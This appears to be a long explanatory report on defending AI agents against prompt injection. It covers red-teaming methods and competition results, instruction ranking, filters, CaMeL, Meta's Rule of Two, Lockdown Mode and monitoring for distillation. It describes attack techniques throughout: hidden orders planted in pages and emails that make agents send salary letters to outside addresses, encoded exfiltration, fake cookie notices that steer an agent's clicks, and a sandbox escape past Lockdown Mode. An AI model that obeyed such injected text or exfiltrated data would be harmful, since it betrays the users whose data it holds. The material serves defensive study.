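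A propaganda network could turn a page into indirect prompt injection by adding a hidden order to cite the network and ignore other sources, or a false statement that the next paragraph came from the user. It would still be prompt injection if the rest of the page were true. Google's search of the web archive found that businesses already plant similar hidden orders to get assistants to recommend them, so the network could easily copy the method.

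"Pro-Russian" describes what the Pravda network's sites publish, but it doesn't establish who pays for them or decides what goes on them. It is also hard to prove from the pages alone that they are intended to influence chatbots, because people and search engines can read them too. Google's May report describes another pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, that was plainly aimed at people. It attached a fabricated montage to a real news video, using a voice that closely matched the journalist's and that Google suspects came from an AI tool. With the Pravda network, a chatbot may instead help to deliver the propaganda, and the chatbot's operator has to decide which sources it should trust.

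## Adversarial testing of deployed systems

Public records of attacks include only what somebody noticed and chose to publish. A company deciding whether to connect an assistant to its mailbox can learn more by red teaming, which means attacking the assistant or paying others to attack it. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The rate depends heavily on who wrote the attacks, how many attempts they had and what the testers counted as an attempt.

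### One test from start to finish

The engineering firm's testers would build a simulated mailbox with invented employees and messages instead of using the real one. They would give the assistant its usual tools for searching, reading and sending mail. A single test could then run as follows.

1. The testers set a legitimate task, such as forwarding this week's supplier quotations to the head of purchasing.
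2. They choose the attacker's goal, which here is to get the latest salary letter sent to an outside address.
3. One supplier's email contains a gap, the injection point, and the testers put the attack text there. The rest of the email is ordinary business.
4. The assistant starts on the task, reads the email and makes whatever tool calls the model produces.
5. A program then inspects the simulated mail system. If the salary letter has gone to the outside address, the attack succeeded, whatever the assistant told the employee.
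6. A second program checks whether the head of purchasing received the quotations.

Without the second check, an assistant that refused to open any email would get a perfect score. The check also separates attacks that disrupt the employee's work, which the employee may notice, from those that don't.

The best-known collection of such tests is *AgentDojo* (2024), which researchers at ETH Zurich built with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. The tasks take place in a simulated office, bank, travel booking system and Slack workspace. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo checks results with fixed programs because a language model is an unreliable judge. AgentDojo also gives the agent each injected goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't complete the goal even then, it may be failing under attack because it lacks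 the ability rather than because it resists the injection.

The AgentDojo paper describes its attacks as relatively simple and expresses hope that others will add stronger ones. A low success rate for the original attacks is therefore weak evidence that a current model resists prompt injection.

### Fixed, adaptive, automated and human attacks

Testers who use a fixed set run the same attack texts against every model. This takes little effort and quickly shows a developer whether a new version has got worse. But fixed sets become less useful over time, because developers can train on published attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its current flagship model, says the company has retired two older injection tests because recent models could no longer improve their scores on them.

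An adaptive attacker studies the defence first and changes the attack until it gets through. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe this as a loop in which the attacker proposes texts, scores them against the defended system, and uses the best to write the next batch. They argue that testers should assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. Even then, a failed attack is hard to interpret, because the defence may be strong or the search may have been poor.

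In automated red teaming, software tries attacks and revises them based on the results. One program may ask a language model to repeatedly rewrite the most successful attacks, while another may train the attacking model on its results. OpenAI trained its attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Software can make thousands of attempts overnight, but it tends to produce variations on whatever its scoring rewards and can miss unusual attacks that a person would try.

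Human competitions produce unusual attack ideas. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search that Nasr's team ran succeeded 69% of the time, while the people in the team's competition collectively succeeded every time. This compares one program with many people. Competitions are also hard to repeat exactly, and contestants choose where to spend their effort, so a model or scenario that few of them attack can look safer than it is.

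### From 11% to 81%

In January 2025 the US government's AI testing centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes an experiment that changed only the attacks. The agents ran the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

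Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the held-back tasks, so its success can't be explained merely by a fit to the examples used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in the bank, the travel system and the Slack workspace, although they weren't designed for those environments.

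CAISI also added more serious goals to AgentDojo, including running a program from an untrusted address and sending out all of a user's cloud files. Across five injected goals, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on the first try and 80% within 25 tries. If each try had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one success in 25 tries would be almost certain. The 80% rate therefore suggests that some cases kept failing however often the testers repeated them.

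The average also gives the same weight to a harmless email to a stranger and the theft of a user's largest files. The theft had a low success rate, but running a malicious program had a high one, and an attacker who does that can then do almost anything else on the machine. A firm should look at the success rate for the attacker's goal it fears most, because the overall average can hide it.

### Two public competitions

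*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a much larger exercise that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, held with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts on agents running 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model failed repeatedly. Automated judges ruled on the entries first, and participants could appeal to human experts.

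| | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Taking forbidden actions | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| Producing forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

The large difference between the first two columns fits the argument that models have trouble recognising where text comes from. But contestants chose which attack to try in which scenario, so the comparison isn't controlled.

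The organisers calculated the overall success rate of 12.7% by dividing successes by user sessions. A session can apparently contain several attempts, so the rate per attempt is only 3.4% (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts). Both rates are correct, but comparing one contest's rate per session with another's rate per attempt can show a difference that comes only from how the rates were calculated.

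The organisers kept 4,700 of the successful attacks as a benchmark and replayed them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. The models broke the rules in 20 to 60% of the tested behaviours after a single query, and most came close to 100% after ten. Every attack had already worked on at least one model, so these figures apply to an attacker who starts with a collection of proven methods.

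Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report a second contest, restricted to indirect injection, with 13 models and 41 scenarios. It added the condition that the user must not find out about the attack, which matters a great deal for espionage. In most scenarios a program first checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model then judged whether the agent's final reply gave any sign of it. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent emails, and the attack has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary that otherwise looks normal.

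The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, a rate of 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rules were the same for all 13 models, but reasoning was off for most of them and on for a few, including Gemini. Contestants could practise as much as they liked before submitting an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634, so the success rate per submission was 12.8%.

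Some of the attacks worked on several models and in about half of the scenarios. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round.

Gray Swan now repeats the contest with new scenarios and models. It held six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI developer Reflection published in November. Reflection is also helping to pay for a three-week bug bounty on indirect injection against production agent harnesses, the software that companies wrap around a model. It calls this the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind. As a sponsor, Reflection is not a neutral judge, but testing production software would remove one of the main weaknesses of the earlier contests,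 which used simulated tools.

### Twelve published defences, tested again

The twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the study that Willison summarised, worked in very different ways, so their failure is harder to attribute to a single flawed approach. Some of them were meant to stop jailbreaks, whereas the table covers defences against prompt injection.

| Kind of defence | Examples | Result of adaptive attacks |
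|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt that marks or repeats trusted text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| Further training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate detector that screens text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A second run of the model with a different task, to see whether the same tool calls appear | MELON | 76% without knowledge of the defence, 95% with it |

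MetaSecAlign let through only 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. MELON's protection came partly from secrecy: when Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking program details of how the defence worked, the attack success rate rose by 19 percentage points. A published defence can't rely on that secrecy, because attackers may have read about it.

The tests favoured the attacker in some ways. When the program attacked a detector, it received the detector's confidence score after each try, which a stranger emailing the engineering firm would never see. That advantage can't explain the whole result, because the human contestants had less information and still produced 123 successful injections against the detectors in the strictest setting. The researchers also used different benchmarks for different defences, so readers can't conclude from the table that PIGuard is better than Spotlighting.

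They criticised the evidence for detectors but did not conclude that detectors are useless. A test can show that a defence is broken, but passing shows only that the defence withstood the attacks somebody tried. Detectors are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks, which are probably most of the attacks a firm will receive.

### Results in developers' own documents

Developers now publish some results of this kind when they release a model. The figures look comparable, but they mostly aren't.

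OpenAI published two results for GPT-6 Astra, one from its own testing and one from Gray Swan, which replayed 1,810 attacks selected from its contests in early 2026. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a passage that includes Anthropic's result for Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* covers Anthropic's own test of the older Opus 4.8 as a browser agent.

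| Model | Who ran the test | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | Up to 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, with GPT-Red | Average per attack | Not specified | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 1, then up to 15 | Not specified by Schneier | 0.2%, then 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, in a browser | Average per attempt | Off, then on | 31.5%, then 0.5% |

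The rates in the table depend on the test used, so they don't rank the models. Opus 4.8 let through 0.5% of single attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, but 31.5% of attempts in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra, has a rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts in Anthropic's document and 27.0% in OpenAI's, although both companies used a Gray Swan benchmark. They probably used different selections of attacks. OpenAI also cautions that its comparison figures may come from later versions of its older models.

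OpenAI's two results for Astra also differ widely. Fifteen independent attacks at 0.21% each would give an attacker about a 3% chance of at least one success, compared with the 8.5% that Gray Swan estimated. The 0.21% may be low because OpenAI used the same automated approach to train Astra and to test it. In its separate jailbreak tests, OpenAI produced half of the prompts with an attacker that it had kept out of training, but it doesn't describe the same precaution for the injection test.

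Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in the document, and that the company ran its agent safety tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production. Anthropic also says the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow certain malicious instructions. The model refused malicious requests from users less often than any other in the comparison, so better resistance to injection doesn't guarantee better resistance to misuse.

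Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model that followed in October, largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use, where the model works from screenshots.

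In February, VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%. The coding result is therefore a poor guide to the risk of running the agent on a desktop.

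The most encouraging result is for browsers, where Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* raises the question of whether the problem is over. The result is a real improvement on the models of a year earlier, but zero failures in 129 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of everything a browser agent encounters. They are not, and attackers will look for situations the scenarios don't cover.

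### Tests for extraction and distillation

Tests for training data extraction are less standardised. A developer that has the training set can measure discoverable memorisation by prompting the model with the openings of passages from the set. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own letters can plant a few invented sentences in the training data, each a known number of times, and see whether anyone can extract them. If a sentence that appeared once is easy to extract, real ones probably are too.

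Testing with fixed prompts can give misleading results for data extraction, as it does for injection. A developer who tested ChatGPT in 2023 with only ordinary text snippets would have missed the training data that the repeated-word attack recovered.

Distillation requires a different kind of test. In an injection test, something forbidden happens at an identifiable moment, but each answer that a distiller collects may be one the developer would happily sell to a customer, and the harm comes from all the answers together. A developer can only test for it by training a student model on its own model's answers and measuring how much the student improves for the money spent. It can then repeat the test with a countermeasure in place, such as shorter explanations. This costs far more than replaying a list of attacks, and the result depends on the skill of whoever trains the student. The robustness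 section of OpenAI's document for GPT-6 Astra covers jailbreaks and prompt injection but neither extraction nor distillation.

### Contestants and intelligence services

A state-sponsored group differs from a contestant in several ways, and they don't all point in the same direction.

Contestants had more information than a real attacker usually has. In the second Gray Swan contest, they could read the whole conversation before writing the attack, and they knew the exact tool call to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Contestants also risked nothing by failing, while a group that repeatedly sends clumsy injections to a ministry may alert its target and lose its server.

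The contests gave attackers far less time and money than a state-sponsored group would have. In both, the prize pool came to roughly $86 per contestant, and the organisers paid less than $5 for each successful attack. The average contestant was not an expert. A small number of skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results, and an intelligence service would hire people like them and give them months. In the second contest, successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, which gives no reason to think that a patient attacker would soon run out of ideas, though three weeks of data can't show how long the trend would last.

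Private methods are harder to account for. Gray Swan shares the attacks on a company's models with that company, which can train against them. If a state keeps an attack secret, the company cannot train against it and no benchmark includes it, so the published rates measure resistance only to methods that people chose to disclose.

Test averages combine attack success rates across many scenarios, but a group that wants one official's mail needs only one success against that official's assistant. The assistant may be more or less vulnerable in that setting than the average indicates. CAISI found that attacks written for one environment worked in three others, which suggests that a group could prepare without knowing the victim's set-up in detail.

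A state-sponsored group would have trouble secretly preparing an attack on a leading commercial assistant. It could practise on a downloadable model without anyone watching, but attacks developed on weaker models often fail on stronger ones. Gray Swan published 95 attacks that beat Alibaba's Qwen but did not work on any of the closed commercial models. The group would therefore probably have to practise on the assistant itself, where the company hosting it can see the attempts.

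A high attack success rate is strong evidence that a capable state could manipulate a system, because the state has everything the contestants had except their view of the conversation. A low rate is good evidence that the system can resist criminals who send the same text to thousands of people, but much weaker evidence that it can resist a group that has picked its target and can wait.

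## Limiting what a manipulated model can do

An attacker who can keep trying will probably get an injection past a model eventually, so defenders also have to plan for a successful injection. Many defences only make a model less likely to follow an attacker's text. A few guarantee that a particular harm can't happen, whatever the text says, provided the software around the model works as designed. These guarantees matter most against a state-sponsored group with a secret method, because a program that blocks all email to outsiders will also block email triggered by an unknown attack.

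### Training a model to rank its instructions

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe how they trained an OpenAI model to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the operator's, then the user's, and last any text that a tool returns. Let B₀ be all the replies the model could give, and Cᵢ the replies that satisfy source i, counting from the top. Then

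Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set contains at least one reply, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if it doesn't.

Suppose the engineering firm has forbidden its assistant to send salary data outside the firm, and a supplier's email tells the assistant to send it. The two instructions conflict, so the model should ignore the one in the email. Taken literally, though, this rule about conflicts lets the model follow any instruction in the email that doesn't conflict with a higher-priority one, such as an instruction to recommend the supplier's new catalogue.

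Each training exercise contains a high-ranked instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, and a blank space for a conflicting message. An attacking model writes that message, tests it on the model in training, and revises it within a fixed number of attempts. A short program grades the replies, and training makes the passing ones more likely. Some exercises contain requests that look forbidden but are allowed, because otherwise a model could score well by refusing every request that mentions a password.

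The researchers paid 127 people to attack the model on exercises of this kind. They succeeded in 36.2% of cases against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained version, despite averaging more attempts per case on the trained version (52, compared with 33). On a fixed set of prompt injections, the model's score rose from 44% to 100%. But when Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the finished version, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing, so training had made successful attacks harder to find but had not eliminated them. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also cites several evaluations in which commercial models failed to follow the ranking.

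### Filtering what goes in and what comes out

An input filter examines text before the model reads it and blocks or rewrites anything that looks like an injection. It only works if it recognises the attack. The EchoLeak email avoided recognition because it was addressed to a human, and Grok's attackers avoided it by encrypting their text. The filter also can't remove every instruction, because ordinary business mail is full of instructions that the employee wants to see, such as "Please return the signed order by Friday."

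An output filter checks the model's reply or tool call before it takes effect, so it can catch an attack however the injection was disguised. A simple filter can search outgoing text for passages from the salary letters, but it will miss them if the model encodes the text first, as Deep Research did in ShadowLeak. A more flexible filter uses a second model as a judge. Guo and colleagues had a copy of their trained model read the whole conversation and score whether the reply respected the ranking. This cut the testers' success from 11.7% to 7.1% of cases, and from about 0.4% to 0.2% of attempts. Because the judge was a copy of the model it checked, both may well have failed on some of the same attacks.

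Filters are still worth having, and the judge slowed the attacking model's progress a lot. But ranking and filtering both depend on a model's learned behaviour, and adaptive attackers have beaten most published defences of this sort.

### CaMeL, step by step

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models, one that can act and one that reads untrusted text. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, turns this idea into a working system. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) called it a break from two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

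Suppose an employee asks the firm's assistant to send the price in the Gdańsk supplier's latest quotation to the head of purchasing.

1. The planning model receives the employee's request and descriptions of the available tools. It never sees the mailbox. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the supplier's latest message, extract the price, look up the head of purchasing in the staff directory, and send the price to that address.
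2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line. It searches the mailbox and stores the message without showing it to the planning model.
3. The interpreter gives the message to the quarantined model and asks for the price. This model has no tools, so it can only return a value.
4. The interpreter attaches tags to each value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the tags record where the value came from and who may read it. The price carries a tag for the supplier's email, and anything calculated from the price inherits that tag.
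5. Before the program sends the email, the interpreter compares the tags on the address and the contents with the firm's policies. It sends the email only if the policies allow it.

Suppose the supplier's message contains a hidden order to find the latest salary letter and send it to an outside address. The quarantined model reads the order and may try to follow it, but it can't search the mailbox or send mail. The program contains no step that fetches a salary letter, and nobody can add one after the planning model has finished. This protection doesn't depend on how the attacker words the order, so a secret method would work no better than a published one.

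The attacker can still try to corrupt the values inside a legitimate plan. Suppose the employee asks for a reply that uses the firm's project notes to answer the supplier's questions. The quarantined model reads the supplier's message and the notes, and an injection can make it copy confidential notes into the reply. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this leak, because the plan already includes sending a reply. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) demonstrates this kind of leak in a two-model agent without tags. With tags, the interpreter blocks the email because the reply is tagged as containing material from staff-only notes and the recipient is an outsider.

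This protection is inconvenient for the firm because a harmless reply based on the notes carries the same tags as a leak. A strict policy will block both, so the firm will have to relax the policy or ask a person to decide. CaMeL also can't ensure that an answer is true. The supplier's email could make the quarantined model report a false price, and the interpreter would deliver it to the head of purchasing with accurate tags.

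### What CaMeL costs and where it leaks

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They ran 949 injected cases from an extended version of AgentDojo on each of five models. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average, ranging from 0% on GPT-5.5 to 36.1% on GPT-4.1. With CaMeL on every agent, the average fell to 0.2%. Ilia Shumailov co-wrote both this study and the original CaMeL paper, but he and his colleagues looked for weaknesses in the earlier work and found an important one.

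On AssetOpsBench, a collection of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to finish its program before any of the data had been read. If the Gdańsk quotation says that the current price is in the attachment, an ordinary assistant opens the attachment, but CaMeL can do so only if the planning model allowed for it. A request to "do whatever the supplier's email asks" is harder still, because the steps are in the email.

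These tests ran without policies, so they measure the effect of separating the models, but not how well the tags stop leaks or how much work the policies would disrupt.

All the remaining attacks came through handovers between agents. In one demonstration, the user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' data on Slack, and the database contained an injection. The first two agents correctly treated its text as untrusted data, but the coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its instructions for a third agent. That agent's planning model treated them as a trusted request and emailed the data to the attacker as well. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with multi-CaMeL, which gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL, and it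 lowered scores on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the two strongest models.

Agents that operate a computer screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program with a branch for each situation the agent might meet, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo's tasks. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a test of everyday computer tasks, so the method works on a screen, but few firms would accept that loss of performance for ordinary office work.

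An attacker can also influence which branch the program takes. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The quarantined model identified this as a cookie notice, so the program followed its branch for closing one, and the click led to the attacker's website. The attack added no new step to the plan. Policies are little help here because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. A click can close a window or make a payment, whereas "send an email" means the same thing everywhere.

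Branches in a program can leak data too. Suppose a program sets a note to "no", changes it to "yes" if a salary letter mentions a bonus, and sends the note outside the firm. If there is no bonus, the note keeps its harmless tag, yet the recipient can infer from the "no" that the letter doesn't mention one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) finds that CaMeL can miss dependencies of this kind, and that Microsoft's FIDES, a similar system, by design doesn't track secrets through such branches. ZombieAgent exploited the same principle when it spelled out data through a choice of fixed addresses. An attacker can't write the program in CaMeL, so the leak occurs only if an employee's request happens to produce a suitable branch. CaMeL also has a strict mode designed to close this channel.

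### The Rule of Two and human approval

Few firms can rebuild their assistants around an interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, offers a simpler test. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
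- it can change something or communicate externally.

The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its last property also covers actions that send nothing out, such as deleting files. The rule applies to a session, so an agent can exchange one property for another as it works. Meta gives the example of an agent that uses the internet first and then loses its ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. The engineering firm's assistant could look up valve prices on the web, close every outbound route, and only then open the mailbox. If it opened the mailbox first, the supplier's email and the employee's private mail would already be in its context when it searched the web.

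An agent can satisfy the rule and still do harm. The recruitment bot that threatened the president in 2022 read strangers' posts and published replies, but it had no private data. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover less serious outcomes, such as misinformation in a reply.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, which usually means that a person approves the action. But people can approve actions out of habit, and Meta itself lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning among the ways its designs can fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 employees each approve 30 actions on each of 22 working days a month, or 132,000 actions a month in total. If one of those actions each month is an attack, the average employee will meet an attack about once every 17 years and will get used to clicking "yes" on the harmless requests in between.

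Approval works better when requests are rare and informative. CaMeL's tags could help because the interpreter can let most actions through and request approval only when private data is about to reach an outsider. Conventional software should also display the real recipient and the full text. If the manipulated model writes the description, the employee may approve a "reply to supplier" without seeing the salary letter in it. Meta hopes that oversight agents will eventually take over some approvals. Repeated requests wouldn't make these agents less careful, but they would be another form of output filter and couldn't guarantee that an attack would be stopped.

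### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, removes most routes by which data can leave. OpenAI introduced it for enterprise plans on 13 February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). The company designed it for people such as executives and security teams, and considers it unnecessary for most users. With the setting on, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request to an attacker's server. It may not show images in ordinary replies. The setting also turns off Deep Research, agent mode, file downloads, and network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor. ShadowLeak needed Deep Research to open a live address, so Lockdown Mode would have blocked that form of the attack.

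OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the setting's limits. Injections can still reach ChatGPT through stored pages and uploaded files and make its answers wrong. The setting doesn't change memory or file uploads, so attacks like Radware's, which altered a user's remembered medical history, remain possible. It also doesn't restrict Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which has separate network settings. In company workspaces, administrators decide which connected apps remain available. OpenAI advises them to avoid enabling any action that writes data unless they are sure an attacker can't see the result. Writing to the support ticket in the Atlassian attack would have failed that test, because the outsider who filed the ticket could read what the tool added.

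Willison (2026) wrote that Lockdown Mode "looks really good". On 5 November, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported that the security company Check Point had found a way round it. ChatGPT can preview a web page inside a conversation, using a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the page can do. A flaw in the handling of pop-up windows let content escape the sandbox and send chat data out. The attack required no click in the desktop program, and it could start from a crafted prompt, a customised version of ChatGPT or a shared chat. OpenAI had fixed the flaw on 18 September and, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, made the fix on its own servers.

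Lockdown Mode restricted the routes OpenAI had considered, but the preview feature provided another, so the bypass didn't require fooling the model into ignoring the restrictions. This is a serious weakness in a setting meant for people with dangerous enemies, but it is also an ordinary software bug that engineers can fix for every user at once by finding and removing the faulty permission.

### Servers that nobody meant to expose

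Ordinary security measures work much better on a server that its owner left open by mistake, because most of the recorded attacks on such servers didn't involve manipulating a model. The table applies four measures to those attacks.

| Measure | Recorded attacks it would have stopped | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| No public address, so that staff connect through a private network | Scans of Ollama and LiteLLM, guesses at default keys, blind prompt injection from the internet | The tampered LiteLLM versions, which arrived as a routine download |
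| Authentication by a separate program in front of the server | Unpaid use, copying of models, forced web requests from Ollama | Scans that only look for an open port, and anyone with a stolen login |
| Outbound traffic only to approved destinations | Downloads of mining programs, and probably the sending of keys by the tampered LiteLLM | Strangers who use an open model for their own work |
| Separate, short-lived keys | Later use of stolen keys, and use of one stolen key to reach other services | The theft itself, and any use before the key expires |

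Removing a model server's public address gives the most protection for the least effort. A firm whose staff all work in one office or on a company network has little reason to let the internet reach its model. Authentication is the next best protection for a server that must stay reachable, but it should not depend entirely on the program it protects. A separate program that checked passwords would have turned away the visitors whom LiteLLM's MCP gateway let in after their tokens failed.

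Limits on outbound traffic matter after an attacker gets in, and they have to cover domain name lookups as well as web connections. In Wiz's blind injection cases, the attackers used a lookup to learn that an agent had run their command. Blocking only web traffic would have prevented the later download, but the attackers would still have learned that the agent was vulnerable.

Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use them. If the firm's key to a commercial model expires after an hour, a thief who returns the next day can't use it to run up the firm's bill. But the tampered LiteLLM code also installed a backdoor, and a backdoor can collect each new key as it arrives. Firms therefore need to keep keys away from programs that don't need them. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes nono, a tool that blocks an agent's access to sensitive files and keeps passwords and keys out of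 its memory. It suits agents on a programmer's own machine better than those that run for long periods on a remote server. OpenClaw can run each session's tool calls in a separate container, but the owner has to turn this on. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the container is "not a perfect security boundary".

None of these measures is new, and a state-sponsored group can get around them without exploiting a language model. A group that took over an administrator's account, as UNC6508 did, could pass the password check, connect through the private network and issue itself new keys.

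## Monitoring for extraction and misuse

A password check can't distinguish a thief with a stolen login from the employee who owns it, so someone has to monitor what the account does afterwards. Distillers are even harder to detect at login, because they often pay for their accounts and ask questions the model is allowed to answer.

### Who can see what

A company that hosts a model, such as Anthropic or Google, handles the text of every prompt and answer. It also has each account's registration and payment details, the network address and time of each request, and the technical metadata that the customer's software attaches.

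The engineering firm sees far fewer accounts but can record more of what its own assistant does. It can log which employee asked a question, where each retrieved document came from, every tool call with its full address or recipient, and whether conventional software allowed the call. If a salary letter got out, the firm could use these records to trace the outgoing request back to the supplier's email that caused it. An owner who runs Ollama has to add a gateway that keeps such a log. A firm that uses an agent on OpenAI's servers depends on OpenAI for the most important log entries.

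Cloudflare, a company that relays and filters web traffic, offers a gateway of this kind. Its *User Insights* explains how the gateway uses session costs to look for stolen credentials and misbehaving agents. For each user, the gateway calculates the cost that 95% of their sessions in the last 30 days stayed within. It flags a session that costs more than twice that amount and more than the level that 99% of all sessions in the organisation stay within. Suppose an employee's level is $2 and the organisation's is $15. The gateway would flag a thief who ran a $40 session with the employee's key, but not one who stopped at $14. It never blocks the flagged session, so a person has to act on the flag.

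This kind of alarm is suited to catching thieves who want free computing time. It probably wouldn't have caught ShadowLeak, because opening one extra web page adds almost nothing to the cost of a long research task. The gateway also needs a user's name with each request. If the firm's software leaves the names out, Cloudflare groups all those requests under one anonymous user, and the thief's $40 can't be separated from the rest of the firm's spending.

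The table shows what each kind of record can reveal.

| Record | Prompt injection | Distillation | Hackers using the model as a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of prompts and answers | The planted instruction, if the log includes retrieved emails and pages | Many variations on one prompt, requests to explain finished answers | Scan results, named targets, faulty malware |
| Accounts and payment | Little | Payment or registration details that many accounts share | Links to accounts of a known group |
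| Network addresses | The server that receives the data | One account at many addresses, or a reseller's address | Servers that investigators know from intrusions |
| Timing and volume | Little, since one request can be enough | Constant use, bursts across many accounts | Working hours, or bulk prompts like APT45's |
| Tool calls | An action that doesn't fit the user's request | Little | An agent that scans or attacks other systems |

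Account details are of little use for detecting indirect injection because the attacker works through the victim's genuine account. Tool calls are the most useful evidence. In the ZombieAgent attack, for example, ChatGPT opened a series of nearly identical web addresses that no user would have asked for.

### Signs of distillation in the September advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI gave American developers a list of signs to look for. Help Net Security, SecureWorld and CyberInsider describe them in some detail:

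- Use around the clock, without idle periods. People sleep and take weekends off, but a script working through a list of prompts doesn't.
- New subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once. Ordinary customers tend to need time to find uses for a model, whereas a distiller arrives with its prompts ready.
- Consumer subscriptions with a whole company's traffic, or an odd balance between subscriptions and API use.
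- One account at many network addresses, or many accounts with similar registration and payment details.
- Sudden changes in identifying metadata, which may mean that a different person or program has taken over the account.
- Thousands to millions of queries on a single topic, with frequent switches between models.

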